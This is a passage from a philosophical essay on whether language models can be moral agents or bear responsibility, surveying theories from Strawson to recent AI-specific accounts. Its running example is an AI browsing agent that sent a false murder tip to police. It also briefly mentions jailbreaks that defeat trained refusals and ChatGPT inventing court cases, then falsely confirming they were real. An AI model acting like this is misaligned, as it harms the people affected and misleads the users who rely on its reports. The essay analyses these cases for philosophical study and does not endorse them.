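These kinds of responsibility would require different things of an AI system. The false tip could reflect on Claude only if Claude had something like cares or values for the tip to express. Asking Claude to justify the tip makes sense only if Claude saw some reason to send it, and a fluent explanation produced afterwards would not prove that it did. To be accountable, Claude would also have to understand what it owed the police and the victims' families.

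Angela Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She objects that Shoemaker's definition of attributability covers too much. Severe obsessive-compulsive disorder explains a great deal about how a person treats others, but most of us don't hold that person responsible for it, or call them a coward when fear of contamination keeps them at home. Smith says George is answerable in both stories and has simply done something worse in one of them. If Martha lost her temper over the carnations, that would not make George responsible in a new sense.

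Smith seems right about George, whose capacities are the same in both stories. Her view fits JoJo less well, since he could explain why he tortures people but may be unable to understand what is wrong with it.

Smith's account also challenges premise 2. Smith thinks that people are responsible for most of their attitudes and for many things they unintentionally fail to do, because these reflect their judgments about what matters. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday did not exercise control over forgetting it, but the friend may still have reason to complain. If so, responsibility does not always require control, and premise 2 should require either control or a connection to the target's judgments. The conclusion still follows, because something that makes no judgments about reasons cannot have that connection.

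Philosophers also disagree about how much a wrongdoer must understand to be blameworthy. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that ignorance excuses a wrongdoer unless it results from something she did while knowing it was wrong. On that view, a slaveholder who sincerely thought slavery permissible might not be blameworthy, and many ordinary wrongdoers might not be either. People who find this hard to accept will want a weaker requirement, such as that the person could and should have known better.

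### Moral agents that nobody may blame

Some researchers separate moral agency from responsibility. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) discusses a proposal by Anderson and Anderson, who work on building ethical principles into machines. Anderson and Anderson hold that a machine can do the morally correct thing in a dilemma, and justify it by citing an acceptable principle, without free will or intentionality, which it would need only to be held responsible. On this view, a machine could be a moral agent that does right and wrong but is never open to praise or blame.

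Behdadi and Munthe point out that this proposal conflicts with the normal assumption that a moral agent does wrong if it is the source of a wrongful act. An evil act could then count against nobody. The proposal also makes responsibility gaps more likely, since the machine would never be to blame.

The proposal does not undermine the argument that only agents can be morally responsible. The argument allows for agents that are not responsible, so a counterexample would have to be something that is responsible without being an agent. Anderson and Anderson do not offer one, and they accept that responsibility requires more than correct behaviour.

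### Design, manipulation and upbringing

A different argument would rule out machine responsibility however capable machines became. Behdadi and Munthe quote the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who says computer systems will always be "the products (direct or indirect) of human behavior". Comparing design with manipulation strengthens the argument. Beth's manipulators chose the values by which she decides. A machine's designers do the same, and they also fix which options it can consider. If secret manipulation excuses Beth, design should excuse every machine permanently.

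Defenders of this comparison argue that even a machine that rewrites its own code does so by standards from its original design. Adding a random element would not change this, they say, because the designers decided to add it. A company also has a design, in its charter and policies, but they say it differs from a machine because its human members have wills that the charter did not create and can change the charter.

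The harder reply is that humans did not choose their starting point either, so if an unchosen starting point disqualifies a machine, it seems to disqualify humans too. Behdadi and Munthe report a version of this reply from Powers, who compares a child's DNA to software and hardware and her upbringing to outside instructions.

Derk Pereboom uses four cases to examine whether people deserve blame when earlier events determine what they do. In each case, a man called Plum kills a man called White. In the first, neuroscientists steer Plum's reasoning directly with radio-like technology. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his upbringing and culture determined his character. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a universe where earlier events determine everything that happens. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between one case and the next, and he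 concludes that Plum does not deserve blame in any of them, in the sense of deserving it simply for what he did.

Fischer tries to stop this progression at the second case. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he holds that direct manipulation rules out responsibility but design at the start of a life does not. A designed person can still grow up and take ownership of how he makes decisions, whereas someone under direct control has no such chance. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes a related view that manipulation excuses people when it bypasses their capacities for control over their mental lives. The neuroscientists bypassed Beth's existing capacities. A good teacher engages a child's capacities, and a designer who makes something new has no earlier capacities to bypass.

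Some parents raise a child to take over the family firm, and we don't think this excuses the child's later frauds. So having a goal in mind, and needing some assurance that the machine will pursue it, doesn't clearly set designers apart from parents. Designers can also leave a machine some freedom in how it pursues a goal. A robot told only to make people happy, and left to learn how, might have enough freedom to be responsible. Language models are closer to that robot than to a thermostat, because developers train them on examples instead of writing a rule for each choice.

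The comparison with manipulation therefore faces a dilemma. If values that come from outside are enough to rule out responsibility, then upbringing rules it out too. If they are not enough, then a machine can't be ruled out just because it has a designer, and we have to look at what the machine can do and how it came to do it. This doesn't show that any existing machine is responsible.

### Capacities in someone

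The argument requires that whoever is blamed for a harm has the relevant capacities, but they need not have caused the harm directly. A drunk driver may lack both control and understanding when he crashes, but people still blame him because they trace the crash back to his decision to drink, when he had both. Similarly, someone might trace the false tip back to decisions by Anthropic's staff, whatever Claude's capacities were.

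Even if moral responsibility requires certain capacities, it does not follow that an account of responsibility needs a theory of them. Courts tried murderers without a theory of life, and one can find out whether a four-year-old understands what a police report is by asking her. Todd and Tognazzini's objection to Fischer and Ravizza even depends on judgments that come before theory. The case of Tony is a problem for Fischer and Ravizza only because readers can see that he is not to blame, while the theory implies that he is.

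Such judgments help less with Beth, about whom philosophers disagree, and even less with a language model. We can change the reasons in the model's instructions and see whether its behaviour changes, much as we imagine a higher price for the concert ticket. But people who agree about the result may disagree about whether the model recognised a reason or merely received different words.

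## What theories of agency say about AI systems

A theory of agency ought to settle disagreements of this kind. Philosophers have applied several such theories to machines, and the theories are easiest to compare when applied to the same system, such as the model that sent the false tip. Such a model works in a loop. It receives text containing its instructions and the content of a web page, and it produces more text. When that text includes a command, such as one to fill in a field, another program carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop runs until the model or the program ends it.

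### Intention and consciousness

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts from five conditions that philosophers commonly set for an action:

1. There is an agent with mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of these is an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The agent's internal states cause this behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
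5. The effect is on someone who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson accepts that computers can meet the last four conditions. In the Philadelphia case, there was an outward event (the form was sent), states inside a computer caused it, and it could have hurt a grieving family.

Johnson denies that computers meet the first condition. She thinks they have no mental states, and that even if they did, they would lack an intention to act, because such an intention comes from freedom. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun at hand, but only John shoots her. On Johnson's account, the difference is that John freely formed an intention to shoot.

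Some people reply that neural networks can be non-deterministic too. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether they are free in the way humans are, and she admits that human freedom is itself "somewhat mysterious". That is a reason to be unsure about computers, but her conclusion that they "can never be" independent moral agents is much stronger. Fischer and Ravizza would also reject her starting point, since they think people can be responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do.

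But Johnson does not regard computers as morally neutral. A landmine may kill a child years after a war, but it explodes because someone designed it to explode and someone else planted it. She says the same of a program that learns how to break into computers. If its designer and user cannot tell exactly what it will do, they are risking other people's safety. On this view, Anthropic gave the false tip by means of a model.

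In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma counts even dogs as agents, but holds that a moral agent must also be able to choose freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases.

Current language models do well on written tests of such abilities. When asked, a model can explain why sending a false murder tip is wrong. But Himma thinks that free choice and moral knowledge both presuppose consciousness, and that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. On his view, then, the model is not a moral agent unless it is conscious. Unlike Johnson, he allows that some future machine might be a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe report that he thinks a sufficiently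 sophisticated machine could be conscious.

### Agency at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, try to do without mental states altogether. They begin with the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features that someone chooses to observe. A doctor records a man's blood pressure and a tailor records the length of his arms. Neither description is wrong, but they support different conclusions. At a given level, something is an agent if it meets three criteria:

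- Interactivity: it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

The browsing model is clearly interactive, since what it does depends on the page it receives. Its autonomy is less clear. Someone who observes only the task and the model's behaviour sees it take many steps without further instruction, but examining the network shows that it produces nothing until it receives text, and that each step is a response to the text before it.

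Whether a model is adaptable also depends on the level at which it is described. The numerical weights that determine the model's responses usually stay fixed while it works, so at that level its rules do not change. At the level of behaviour they seem to change, because a model that gets an error message from one form may fill in the next one differently. The model is therefore an agent at one level and not at another. Floridi and Sanders accept this kind of result because they hold that agency always depends on the level.

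For Floridi and Sanders, moral agency depends on a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. If we count the false reports a system sends to the police and set the threshold at zero, one false report makes the system evil. Calling it evil implies nothing about its motives, and they say explicitly that a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. A machine can therefore be a source of evil without deserving blame for it.

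Floridi and Sanders defend leaving out mental states by arguing that nobody has direct access to anyone else's. But the resulting class of moral agents is very large. A spam filter that sorts incoming mail, clears out old messages on its own schedule and revises its rules when a user corrects it meets all three criteria. If the threshold is never to delete a genuine message, one mistaken deletion makes the filter evil. Floridi and Sanders accept the larger class of moral agents as a drawback of their approach. The drawback may be acceptable to an engineer who wants to identify harmful programs and switch them off. But the approach offers little help to someone asking whom to blame, because it separates moral agency from blame at the outset.

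### Agency as the best explanation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also avoided looking for a hidden ingredient of agency. Taking what he called the "intentional stance" towards a system means predicting its behaviour by asking what it believes and wants. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) quotes him as saying that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system.

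Dennett's intentional stance works fairly well for the false tip. Someone who supposed that the model was trying to produce a realistic example of a task could have predicted that it would write a plausible message. Without a computer, no one could realistically calculate the same result from the network's weights. But on Dennett's definition, agency seems to depend on who is doing the predicting. A being that could do the calculation in its head might not need to suppose that the model was trying to do anything.

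List keeps Dennett's method but treats successful explanation as evidence of agency, not as its definition. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to drive. Similarly, physicists infer that gravity is real because it explains how things move. On this account, a system can be an agent even if nobody treats it as one, and an observer who treats a system as an agent can be wrong.

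List applies this method to three conditions for free will.

- Intentional agency is the capacity to pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how they are to be. One objection is that language models give inconsistent answers when people reword a question, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. List cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text might develop beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode positions in space and time.
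- Alternative possibilities are different courses of action that the agent could take. A computer chip may allow only one next state. But List argues that what matters is what is possible given a description of the agent, and the description "has the tip form open and has to carry out an example task" allows for both submitting the form and leaving the page.
- Causal control means that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. List raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. Without that intention he would not raise it, and with the same intention in similar circumstances he would raise it again.

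Causal control is easier to test in a language model than in a person, because researchers can't put a person back in exactly the same situation. With a model, they could change its instructions or the internal states that seem to represent its goal, then give it the same input again.

List thinks there are good reasons to regard many existing AI systems as intentional agents, but he does not claim that any of them has free will. He rules out free will for a simple chess computer because a rule that assigns a next move to each position explains its play just as well without mentioning choice. If a system is so complex that such explanations are "practically infeasible", he would allow that attributing free will to it is warranted.

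This seems to make agency depend on the observer again, because what is feasible depends on who is explaining. A model might lose its free will if researchers learned to trace every output through the network. List could reply that even a complete account of the neurons that moved his arm would be too detailed to identify what made the difference, since slightly different neurons would have raised it too. His intention would still be the better explanation. But one could say the same of the chess computer, whose goal of winning stays the same when it runs on a different chip. List acknowledges in a note that a rule defined by the computer's goal may not have eliminated choice. His account makes agency less dependent on the observer than Dennett's does, but he has not fully explained where the line falls.

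Passing the three tests would not make the model responsible for the tip. List calls free will a descriptive notion because having it only means having the capacities that make explanations in terms of choice apply. Great apes plausibly have free will, but we don't hold them responsible for what they do. List calls responsibility a normative notion, and he thinks a system must also have moral agency to bear it, including the capacity to think about moral matters. He therefore treats free will as necessary for responsibility but not sufficient.

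### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models cannot be responsible at all. Keshet says a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does, which requires that its thoughts mean something to it ("intrinsic intentionality") and that it can regard its actions as its own. Keshet holds that language models lack both.

Keshet puts language models in the same category as thermometers. A thermometer that shows 22°C has no thought about the temperature. Its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. By contrast, a person who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought that means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog.

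The title refers to how a model produces text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a false tip on one run and a harmless search on the next. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because randomness does not make anyone the author of an act.

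That is right, but people who think models are agents can agree. List says that free choices may be predictable, and gives the example of always ordering a non-alcoholic drink when he goes to a restaurant. Setting the program always to pick the most probable token also removes the randomness without settling whether the model is an agent.

The argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing means anything to the model. Keshet gives two main reasons. One is that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it learns statistical patterns instead of meanings. But Levinstein and Herrmann point out that what training rewards may differ from what it produces. Keshet also says that developers do not use sampling during training, which is true of training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, though, the model generates its own answers, and developers adjust it according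 to how well those answers score.

The other reason is that a model trained on text knows words only by their relations to other words. Some models also process images, but Keshet notes that they often rely too much on text and describe things that are not in the image. Such errors are good evidence that a model's connection to the world is weak, but not that it has none. A model that browses the web has a further connection, because a website's response depends on what the model does.

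Keshet also points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, then defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. We could test this by showing the model both passages and asking which it stands by. If it gave a sensible answer and stuck to it, Keshet could still call the answer a simulation of commitment. But then no behaviour would count against Keshet's claim, and the dispute would be about what commitment is.

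### Can a trained system have firm constraints?

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) looks only at how a system controls its behaviour and makes no assumptions about consciousness or inner meaning. Sarma argues that an agent must be able to treat some boundaries as non-negotiable and to stop whatever it is doing when it is about to cross one, and that anything lacking these abilities is an instrument. For example, a pilot whose cockpit readings contradict each other stops relying on them because carrying on is impermissible, without first calculating that stopping has a higher expected value.

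According to Sarma, language models lack firm constraints because they are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and scores each new answer with a single number. Developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Accuracy, politeness and safety are all combined in that number. If accuracy is worth 100 points, Sarma says, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Its preferences can therefore differ in strength, but any of them can be outweighed.

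A single score can represent a firm priority as long as the less important value has a limit. Suppose a true answer earns 100 points and satisfaction adds between 0 and 10. The most pleasing false answer then scores 10 and the least pleasing true answer scores 100, so a system that maximises the score will never choose an answer it has identified as false.

Uncertainty makes Sarma's point stronger. Suppose a true answer scores 100 points and pleasing the user adds up to 10. An answer that is certainly true but pleases nobody scores 100. An answer that is 95% likely to be true and pleases the user as much as possible has an expected score of 95 + 10 = 105, so the system would choose it. It would accept any risk of a falsehood below 10% to please the user that much. If accuracy were worth 1,000 points, it would accept any risk below 1%, but the limit would never fall to zero. However, people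 with firm principles take such risks too. Someone who would never kill for convenience still drives to the shops, despite the small risk of killing someone on the way.

Another problem is that Sarma describes the model in use as always producing the output with the highest training score. A finished language model does not normally calculate that score. It calculates probabilities for the next token, using weights learned in training.

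Sarma relies on the same distinction to defend human agency against the objection that humans are products of optimisation too. Sarma replies that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced brains that run by their own logic, "shaped by selection but not constitutively governed by it". The same could be true of a trained network. Training adjusts every weight directly, which evolution does not do to the connections in a brain, so the two cases may differ in degree. But the method of training does not rule out that a model has acquired something that works as a firm constraint, and researchers would have to investigate each model to find out whether it has.

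The evidence about existing models partly supports Sarma. Users have found prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get models to do what developers trained them to refuse, and models often agree with users' false statements. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and when they asked whether the cases were real, it answered that they were. These failures show that many trained constraints fail under pressure, but not that all must.

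Sarma also uses this example to argue against Dennett. The lawyers treated ChatGPT as an agent that knew the law, and wrongly predicted that it would not invent cases. But they may simply have attributed the wrong goal to it. Someone who supposed it was trying to give users what they asked for would have predicted both the invented cases and the false assurance. Sarma's own explanation, that the system was maximising a reward, also attributes something like a goal to it.

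Developers can also constrain a model from outside. A program that blocked every form submission would have stopped the Philadelphia tip however the model had been trained. Sarma does not count such a filter, because the model itself would not recognise what was wrong with the tip. This is a reasonable view of what following a norm requires, but the combined system would still have had a constraint that no amount of reward could override.

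Sarma holds that a system is either an agent or an instrument. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that language models show "sophisticated norm-sensitivity" but bear no responsibility under the norms they respond to. This view fits the browsing model better, since its behaviour changes with its instructions but nobody could require it to make amends to the police.

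### Moral agency without consciousness

Himma's objection would still apply to a model with perfectly firm constraints, because the model might feel nothing. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent need not have feelings. She uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, such as how pain feels. She accepts that a moral agent must be able to use information in memory and reasoning, an ability that some philosophers also call consciousness.

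Semler considers four capacities that moral agency requires and argues that none of them depends on experience.

- Action requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything.
- Having moral concepts requires the ability to use them well. A blind person can have the concept of red, and a being that has never felt pain could know that people try to avoid it and that causing it is usually wrong.
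- Responding to moral reasons requires noticing them, counting them for or against an action, and deciding differently when they change.
- Moral understanding requires abilities such as explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and applying the explanation to a similar case. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters morally that someone is one.

The people in the examples are all conscious, even if they lack a particular experience, so critics can reply that some minimal acquaintance with pleasure and pain makes the rest of moral understanding possible. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She answers that the critics must explain why a slight acquaintance with pain would help anyone understand, say, betrayal or the life of an octopus.

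Semler and Himma may disagree less than they seem to. If punishment is meant to make a wrongdoer feel ashamed, punishing a being without feelings is futile, and Semler accepts that some practices of praise would be out of place for such a being. But she maintains that it could still be praiseworthy for helping a stranger because helping was right. In the terms introduced earlier, an act could be attributable to it even if some ways of holding it accountable made no sense.

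Semler says that simple chatbots are not moral agents. A browsing model is a harder case. Her four capacities suggest what to look for, such as whether the model that can explain why false police reports are wrong also treats this as a reason when filling in a form. On July 18 it apparently did not. A single failure proves little, since people overlook reasons too, but a model that can discuss a reason and never acts on it would be much like Tony, who could not see one person's pain as a reason not to slap that person.

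### Facts about the system and the meaning of "agent"

The theories give different verdicts on the browsing model, and different things would change them.

| Account | Verdict on the browsing model | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Not an agent on its own | Nothing, since she excludes all computers |
| Himma | Not a moral agent unless it is conscious | Evidence of consciousness |
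| Floridi and Sanders | An agent, if one observes its behaviour over a whole task | Observing it at another level |
| Dennett | An agent, if attributing goals to it predicts its behaviour well | Repeated failures of prediction |
| List | Plausibly an agent, but not responsible without moral cognition | An equally good explanation that mentions no goals |
| Keshet | Not responsible | A different kind of system, whose states mean something to it |
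| Sarma | An instrument | A way of stopping that is independent of optimisation |
| Semler | Undecided, but consciousness is not required | Evidence about the four capacities |

We can separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about words by imagining that researchers knew everything about how the model works. They would know whether it has stable states that function as beliefs, whether changing those states changes what it does, and which of its constraints hold under pressure. These are factual questions, and current methods can make progress on them. Whether the model is conscious is presumably a factual question too, but there is no agreed test for it, and knowing every detail of the network might not settle it.

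Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Johnson could agree with Floridi and Sanders about everything that happened on July 18 and still deny that the model acted, because she, unlike them, requires an intention. List and Keshet could agree that some internal state plays the full functional role of a belief and still disagree about whether it is one. Sarma might accept that a trained model never violates a certain constraint and still deny that it is following a norm. Semler and Himma would still disagree about whether consciousness matters for moral agency if they knew exactly which machines were conscious.

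Behdadi and Munthe conclude that the dispute between the standard and functionalist views has little bearing on how to treat machines in practice. This is true for some purposes. An engineer who wants to prevent another false tip needs to know what the model will do with the next form, and can find that out without defining "agent". The police would find it harder to do without a definition if they wanted to know whether to blame the model as well as the company, because several of these definitions already include a view about what blame requires.

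## Starting from the practice of holding responsible

If a definition of "agent" already includes a view about what blame requires, it may be quicker to discuss blame directly, as Behdadi and Munthe recommend. They want philosophers to ask how far people should include machines in responsibility practices (shared ways of blaming, praising, excusing and demanding justification) instead of asking what makes something a moral agent and whether machines qualify. They think this can be discussed "without ever using the term 'moral agent'".

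### The case for dropping "moral agent"

Behdadi and Munthe first argue that philosophers have overemphasized consciousness. Those who require it usually do so because they think it is needed for something else, such as moral reasoning, free choice or the ability to respond to blame. But one can understand most of these as dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances, and a machine might have those dispositions whether or not it is conscious.

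They also find that people in the debate use the same words for different things. Some hold that responsibility requires moral agency, some that moral agency requires responsibility, and others have coined terms such as "surrogate agency" and "virtual responsibility". Two philosophers who seem to disagree about whether a machine is a moral agent may be discussing different properties.

The last part of their case is about whether disagreements over moral agency change what people do. The philosopher Linda Johansson accepts that moral agents may need mental states, but points out that we detect such states in other people through their behaviour. She concludes that we should treat anything that behaves the same way as though it has them too. Someone who follows her rule will treat a machine just as a functionalist would, although the two disagree about what moral agency is.

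This last step works only for people who accept Johansson's rule. Johnson could reply that knowing how computers are made weakens the inference from their behaviour to mental states, just as knowing that someone is acting weakens the inference from tears to grief. Behdadi and Munthe also give a precautionary reason for the rule: it is better to wrongly treat some things as moral agents than to exclude real ones. But wrongly treating things as moral agents can also harm people. If people blame a model that cannot be blameworthy, its developer may escape deserved blame.

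Their new question still has practical advantages. It lets us ask whether the police should demand an explanation from the model as well as from Anthropic, and how much weight to give its answer, instead of whether Claude was a moral agent on July 18. Behdadi and Munthe say such decisions should depend on the value of the machine's task, the harm it might do, and the effects of letting it share responsibility with people. They mention Sven Nyholm's idea that humans and machines can share responsibility within a team, and John Sullins's comparison of machines with dogs that people breed and train for particular jobs. For a machine that keeps learning, they prefer the comparison with a child whom adults gradually treat as more responsible.

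Accounts that start from the practice of holding responsible can still treat the old criteria of consciousness, rationality and independence from a designer as reasons for including or excluding a machine. But anyone who cites one of these criteria has to say why it matters for the practice in question. Consciousness may matter for punishment, as Himma argues, but perhaps not at all if the police only want to know why a form was sent.

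### The demarcation problem

Behdadi and Munthe concede that their approach creates a "demarcation problem", which they compare to one in debates about the moral status of animals. A criterion strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some humans who ought to be included, and loosening it to include all of them may also let in machines that ought to be left out.

Most people blame adults with psychopathy who are cruel, including those who feel very little guilt, so exempting language models because they feel no guilt would fit poorly with our practice. If we instead include anyone who can state a moral rule, apply it to a clear case and give a reason, nearly all adults qualify, but so do current language models. Requiring participants to be human would exclude the models, but it would give no reason for excluding them, and we would still need another rule to exempt small children.

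Behdadi and Munthe say they are unsure how serious the problem is, and that there may be good grounds for excluding some people. The problem looks less serious if someone can be held responsible in some ways but not others. Parents expect an apology from a six-year-old but would not want a court to try her, and they expect more of her as she grows up. People who are excluded from blame also need not lose protection from harm. Babies cannot be blamed, but no one thinks this makes it acceptable to hurt them. Some moral theories do tie protection to blame, however, and for people who accept those theories, drawing the line in the wrong place would be a more serious mistake.

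A theory of agency also has a demarcation problem. Himma requires moral agents to understand right and wrong, and some humans do not. Himma can present their exclusion as a discovery about them, but Behdadi and Munthe treat where to draw the line as a decision, so they owe a justification to anyone it excludes.

### Resentment and the participant stance

The idea of starting from responsibility practices goes back to Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson was writing about determinism, the view that earlier events determine everything that happens. Those he called optimists thought that blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they are socially useful. Pessimists thought that nobody can deserve blame without a kind of freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson thought both sides had overlooked what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment,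 gratitude and indignation. These are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions.

Behdadi gives an example in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*. Someone shoves you hard in the back in a cafeteria queue. You say "ouch" and give him a disapproving look. If he raises his open hands and looks surprised, you gather that he didn't mean it, and your resentment fades even though your back hurts just as much. Indignation is the same kind of response on someone else's behalf, and guilt is the response to your own conduct.

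We take the participant stance towards someone when we are open to these attitudes in dealing with them. The alternative is the objective stance, in which we treat a person as a case to manage or cure. A nurse may take the objective stance for an hour with a delirious patient. Strawson denied that anyone could take it towards everybody permanently. He also thought determinism would not require this, since determinism does not imply that everyone always has an excuse or an exemption.

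Philosophers still dispute how Strawson's argument works. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes two common readings. On one, people are psychologically incapable of giving up reactive attitudes altogether. On the other, nobody can support or criticise the whole of a practice using notions that the practice itself constitutes. She notes that neither reading would lead one to expect Strawson to accuse his opponent of a contradiction, as he does. McGeer (2014) also finds in the essay an appeal to the consequences of our practices.

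The psychological reading is little help with machines. Even if people cannot stop resenting one another, most can easily take the objective stance towards software, as Anthropic did after the false tip.

Some of Strawson's followers draw a stronger conclusion, which the philosopher Daniel Tigard sums up as "holding is conceptually prior to being responsible". On this view, to be responsible is to be the sort of thing that it is fitting to blame, not to have a separate property that people detect first and then respond to with blame. We find out what is fitting by looking at how people blame and excuse.

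Humour is similar. Whether a joke is funny is presumably connected to whether it amuses people, and nobody needs a theory of funniness before laughing. But not everything people laugh at is funny, since someone may laugh because they misheard.

### Responsibility by agreement and by appearance

Before Behdadi and Munthe wrote, two philosophers had tried to extend responsibility to computers without settling whether computers are agents. In *Responsible computers?* (2006), Stahl proposed calling computers "quasi-responsible". He regards responsibility as something people ascribe to a subject so that they can attach sanctions to it and so bring about a desirable state of society. Holding computers responsible in this way might be useful, but he admits that one cannot infer that something is the case from the fact that it ought to be. He therefore uses "quasi-responsible" to attach sanctions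 to a computer without claiming that it meets the traditional conditions for responsibility.

Stahl's example is the planning software that a large multinational company depends on. Such software collects data, models markets and structures decisions that may lead to people losing their jobs. Its code represents centuries of work, and people can rarely trace an effect to one programmer. If the software were quasi-responsible, people could blame it and stop using it, or a court could ban it, which he compares to a death sentence.

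Stahl accepts that sanctions of this kind end up affecting humans, such as the vendor and the shareholders. They could deter only through these humans, since he says that computers lack fear. The software is therefore sanctioned without taking any part in the practice of holding responsible. Similarly, a city may be wise to close a dangerous bridge, especially if nobody can find out which engineer made the mistake, but no one needs to call the bridge quasi-responsible. Stahl's account does leave agency out, but it is then hard to distinguish from product regulation.

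Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, bases a machine's responsibility on how it appears to the people who deal with it. He points out that even a court deciding whether a defendant acted freely can only reconstruct the crime from outward evidence. He argues that if appearance is enough for humans, it should be enough for robots. A robot is "virtually" responsible to the extent that it appears to have the capacities we expect of a moral agent, and virtual punishment would only have to make it appear to suffer. He thought that no robot of the time appeared to have those capacities. Until one did, designers and users should take the blame for bad outcomes unless they could show that they were not responsible.

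Language models come much closer to meeting the condition. A model can apologise, explain itself and promise to do better in words that many people would accept from a colleague. But its developer influences how contrite it sounds. If responsibility depended on appearance, a company could shift some of the responsibility to its product by training it to apologise more convincingly.

Coeckelbergh could say that a trained apology is a misleading appearance, since he thinks some perceptions and reconstructions are more adequate than others. But it is hard to explain what makes one more adequate than another without appealing to something behind the appearance. A court, for example, prefers one account of a crime because it thinks that account is more likely to match what the defendant knew and intended. The court may have access only to appearances, but it uses them as evidence of a state of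 mind.

### Dogs at play

Behdadi's own account requires a moral agent to take part in a responsibility practice, so appearance alone is not enough. Behdadi argues that dogs and other canids are moral agents because they participate in such a practice, and anything that does so is a moral agent.

The evidence comes from play. A dog that wants to play crouches on its front legs with its hindquarters in the air. This "play bow" signals that the bites and growls that follow are not serious. Stronger dogs bite more gently than they could and sometimes roll onto their backs to let a weaker partner win. Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce summarise the rules as asking first, being honest, following the rules and admitting when you are wrong.

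Behdadi quotes a description of two dogs called Jethro and Zeke. When Jethro bit too hard, play stopped for a moment, and Jethro bowed to show that he had not meant to. Play could go on only if Zeke trusted the bow. Behdadi reads the pause as a demand for an explanation and the bow as the explanation, much like the look and the raised hands in the cafeteria. Dogs avoid or chase off others that keep breaking the rules, but they are lenient with puppies, as people are with small children.

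One objection is that dogs follow the rules only to avoid being bitten or shunned. Behdadi replies that play rarely turns into fighting, even when one dog is much bigger and has little to fear from the other. Behdadi thinks the better explanation is that dogs have internalised the rules and follow them without a threat. But a big dog may also hold back because it wants the game to continue, and evolution could have given dogs an inhibition against biting playmates that doesn't require them to grasp a rule.

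Behdadi also argues that wolves and humans both live in cooperative groups, so both need ways to limit conflict. Similar practices may therefore rest on similar dispositions. This makes the comparison more plausible, although species often evolve different solutions to the same problem, as birds and insects did with wings.

Even someone who accepts everything Behdadi says about play may deny that it makes dogs moral agents. On the usual view, a dog that steals a roast does no wrong because it cannot reflect on what it is doing. Behdadi answers that this objection assumes the theory in dispute. People make many moral judgments automatically, and the reasons they give afterwards often do not match what moved them. This reply shows that requiring constant reflection would exclude too many humans. It does not count against the weaker requirement that a moral agent be able to reflect when challenged,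 which most adults can do and dogs presumably cannot.

Behdadi's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, extends the approach to AI and describes moral agency as the competence to participate in responsibility practices. One might look for this competence in a machine by comparing it with the dogs. Zeke needs Jethro to notice the reaction, respond to it and then bite more gently. A language model can do the first two, at least within a conversation. But because its weights usually stay fixed, it may make the same mistake in the next conversation unless someone saves the correction or retrains the model. After the false tip, it was Anthropic that received the complaint and had to ensure that the correction lasted.

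### The impostor nurse and the accused traveller

The most direct dispute about whether an account of responsibility can start from blame took place in 2021. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard 2021) contrasts the view that responsibility is a process, in which our attitudes and practices determine who is responsible, with the view that it is an objective property of the person or thing we are judging. Tigard does not fully endorse either view, but he argues that our practices can often adapt to AI systems.

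Tigard relies on Shoemaker's division of responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability. A system with no regard for others may not be accountable, but it could still be responsible in one of the other two ways if it had the relevant feature. People could also hold a learning system responsible in a limited sense by giving it negative feedback that changes its later behaviour. Tigard notes in passing that we fine companies even though it is implausible that a company could respond to punishment as a person does.

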